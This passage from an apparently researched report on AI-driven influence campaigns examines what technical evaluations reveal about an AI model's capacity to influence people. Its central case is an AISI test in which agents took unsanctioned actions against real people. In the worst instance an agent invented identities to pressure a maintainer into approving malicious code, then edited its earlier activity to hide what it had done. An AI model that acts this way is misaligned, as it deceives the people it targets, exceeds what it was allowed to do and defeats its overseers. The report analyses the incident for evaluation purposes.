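4. agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals and share out the tasks again.

The paper calls the top level speculative. Most operations in OpenAI's reports seem to belong to the first two levels, where the model's technical skill matters least.

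Schroeder and colleagues expect campaigns that combine people and AI to come before autonomous swarms. People contribute accounts, local knowledge and trusted reputations, while AI contributes volume, translation and many variations on a message. They cite a state-backed campaign that published more articles after it adopted AI, and a survey experiment that detected no loss of credibility. They also cite experiments in which small open models on ordinary computers cheaply produced short political messages in the voice of an invented person. Nobody has yet tested such models in a coordinated real-world campaign.

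Marcus, one of the *Science* authors, sees clearer signs of automation. *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, his article, cites leaked documents that describe GoLaxy as a system that collects data on people, profiles them and creates AI personas for large operations. The Digitalist Papers' *Misunderstanding AI's Democracy Problem* (2026) argues that AI helps good and bad actors alike to pursue the goals they always had. One example is foreign intelligence officials who once lacked staff with the right languages. On that view, AI makes the most difference to operators who already have everything they need except good text.

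### The July 2026 incident

The clearest case of an AI agent combining technical work with attempts to influence people happened by accident. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which seven models tried to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network, in 122 runs. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure what the models could do at their best. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

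AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, where a human maintainer had to approve the code. The agent researched the maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press for approval. This is social engineering, which means deceiving people to get past security. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

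Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. They looked for workarounds after failing to finish a hard task, though some also did so when they had what they needed to finish it properly. In several runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules.

The two GPT-5.6 Sol actions came from one run, so the figures imply that Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. The other five models never did so in their 44 runs. It is unclear from the counts whether they lacked the skill or the inclination. The nine Mythos 5 runs are also not independent evidence, because most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, and some later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

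#### What each skill contributed

The agent needed technical skill before it had any reason to approach the maintainer. It had to write a code change, operate accounts and find out who could approve the change. A model that failed the technical tests badly would probably not have got as far as contacting the maintainer, however persuasive it was.

Technical skill alone was not enough either. The last barrier was a person's judgement, so the agent attempted social engineering. An inability argument that covers only software barriers would leave out this route.

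The incident shows that agents may try to deceive people without being told to, but it is much weaker evidence about how well they can do it. The attempts failed, and there were too few to estimate how often they would work. Project maintainers are also hard to deceive, since checking other people's code is part of their job. AISI nevertheless judged that several of the attempts failed only because people were vigilant, and only narrowly.

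Even weak persuasion could be dangerous if an agent's technical skill lets it make many attempts. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of getting any one maintainer to approve bad code. If it approaches 50 projects and the outcomes are independent, its chance of at least one approval is

1 − 0.95^50 = 92%

Real maintainers warn each other, so the outcomes would not be independent and the true figure would be lower. But the calculation shows how a model with ordinary social skill could become a serious threat as it gets better at finding targets and operating accounts.

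AISI discovered the incident when its security staff noticed suspicious network traffic. The test's score would not have revealed it. A standard persuasion experiment would not have either, because researchers in those experiments tell the model to persuade.

AISI advises caution in interpreting the case. It does not know when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and the evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI said the conditions did not reflect ordinary use, according to Human Resources Director's *AI agent sent malicious files to real people during safety test* (2026). That is a fair objection to using the incident to estimate how often such behaviour occurs, but the incident is still evidence of what the agents were able to attempt.

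### Where technical tests are still evidence about influence

Technical tests are informative about a model's influence when the model itself must do the work needed to reach people. This applies to a model that has escaped human control, an autonomous swarm, and an attack in which deceiving someone is one of many steps.

Some technical tests are far more useful than others for judging whether a model could run an influence campaign. Tests of whether an agent can acquire resources, manage accounts and keep working for weeks are directly relevant to the steps of a campaign. Hacking tests are relevant to some steps, such as taking over other people's accounts. No step requires knowledge of pathogens, so a low biology score is useful only as a rough sign of general ability.

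The evaluator also has to test the model with software that an operator could add. Anthropic notes that freely downloadable frameworks, such as PentAGI, now reproduce much of what attackers once had to build to run AI agents. A model that loses track of its accounts when given only a prompt might manage them well with such a framework and a database.

Even then, the result applies only to a model working without human help. A developer can reasonably argue that nobody will supply the missing steps for a model in a sealed test environment, but not for one that anyone may download, because the Dark Clark operators could easily have supplied accounts, staff and a plan.
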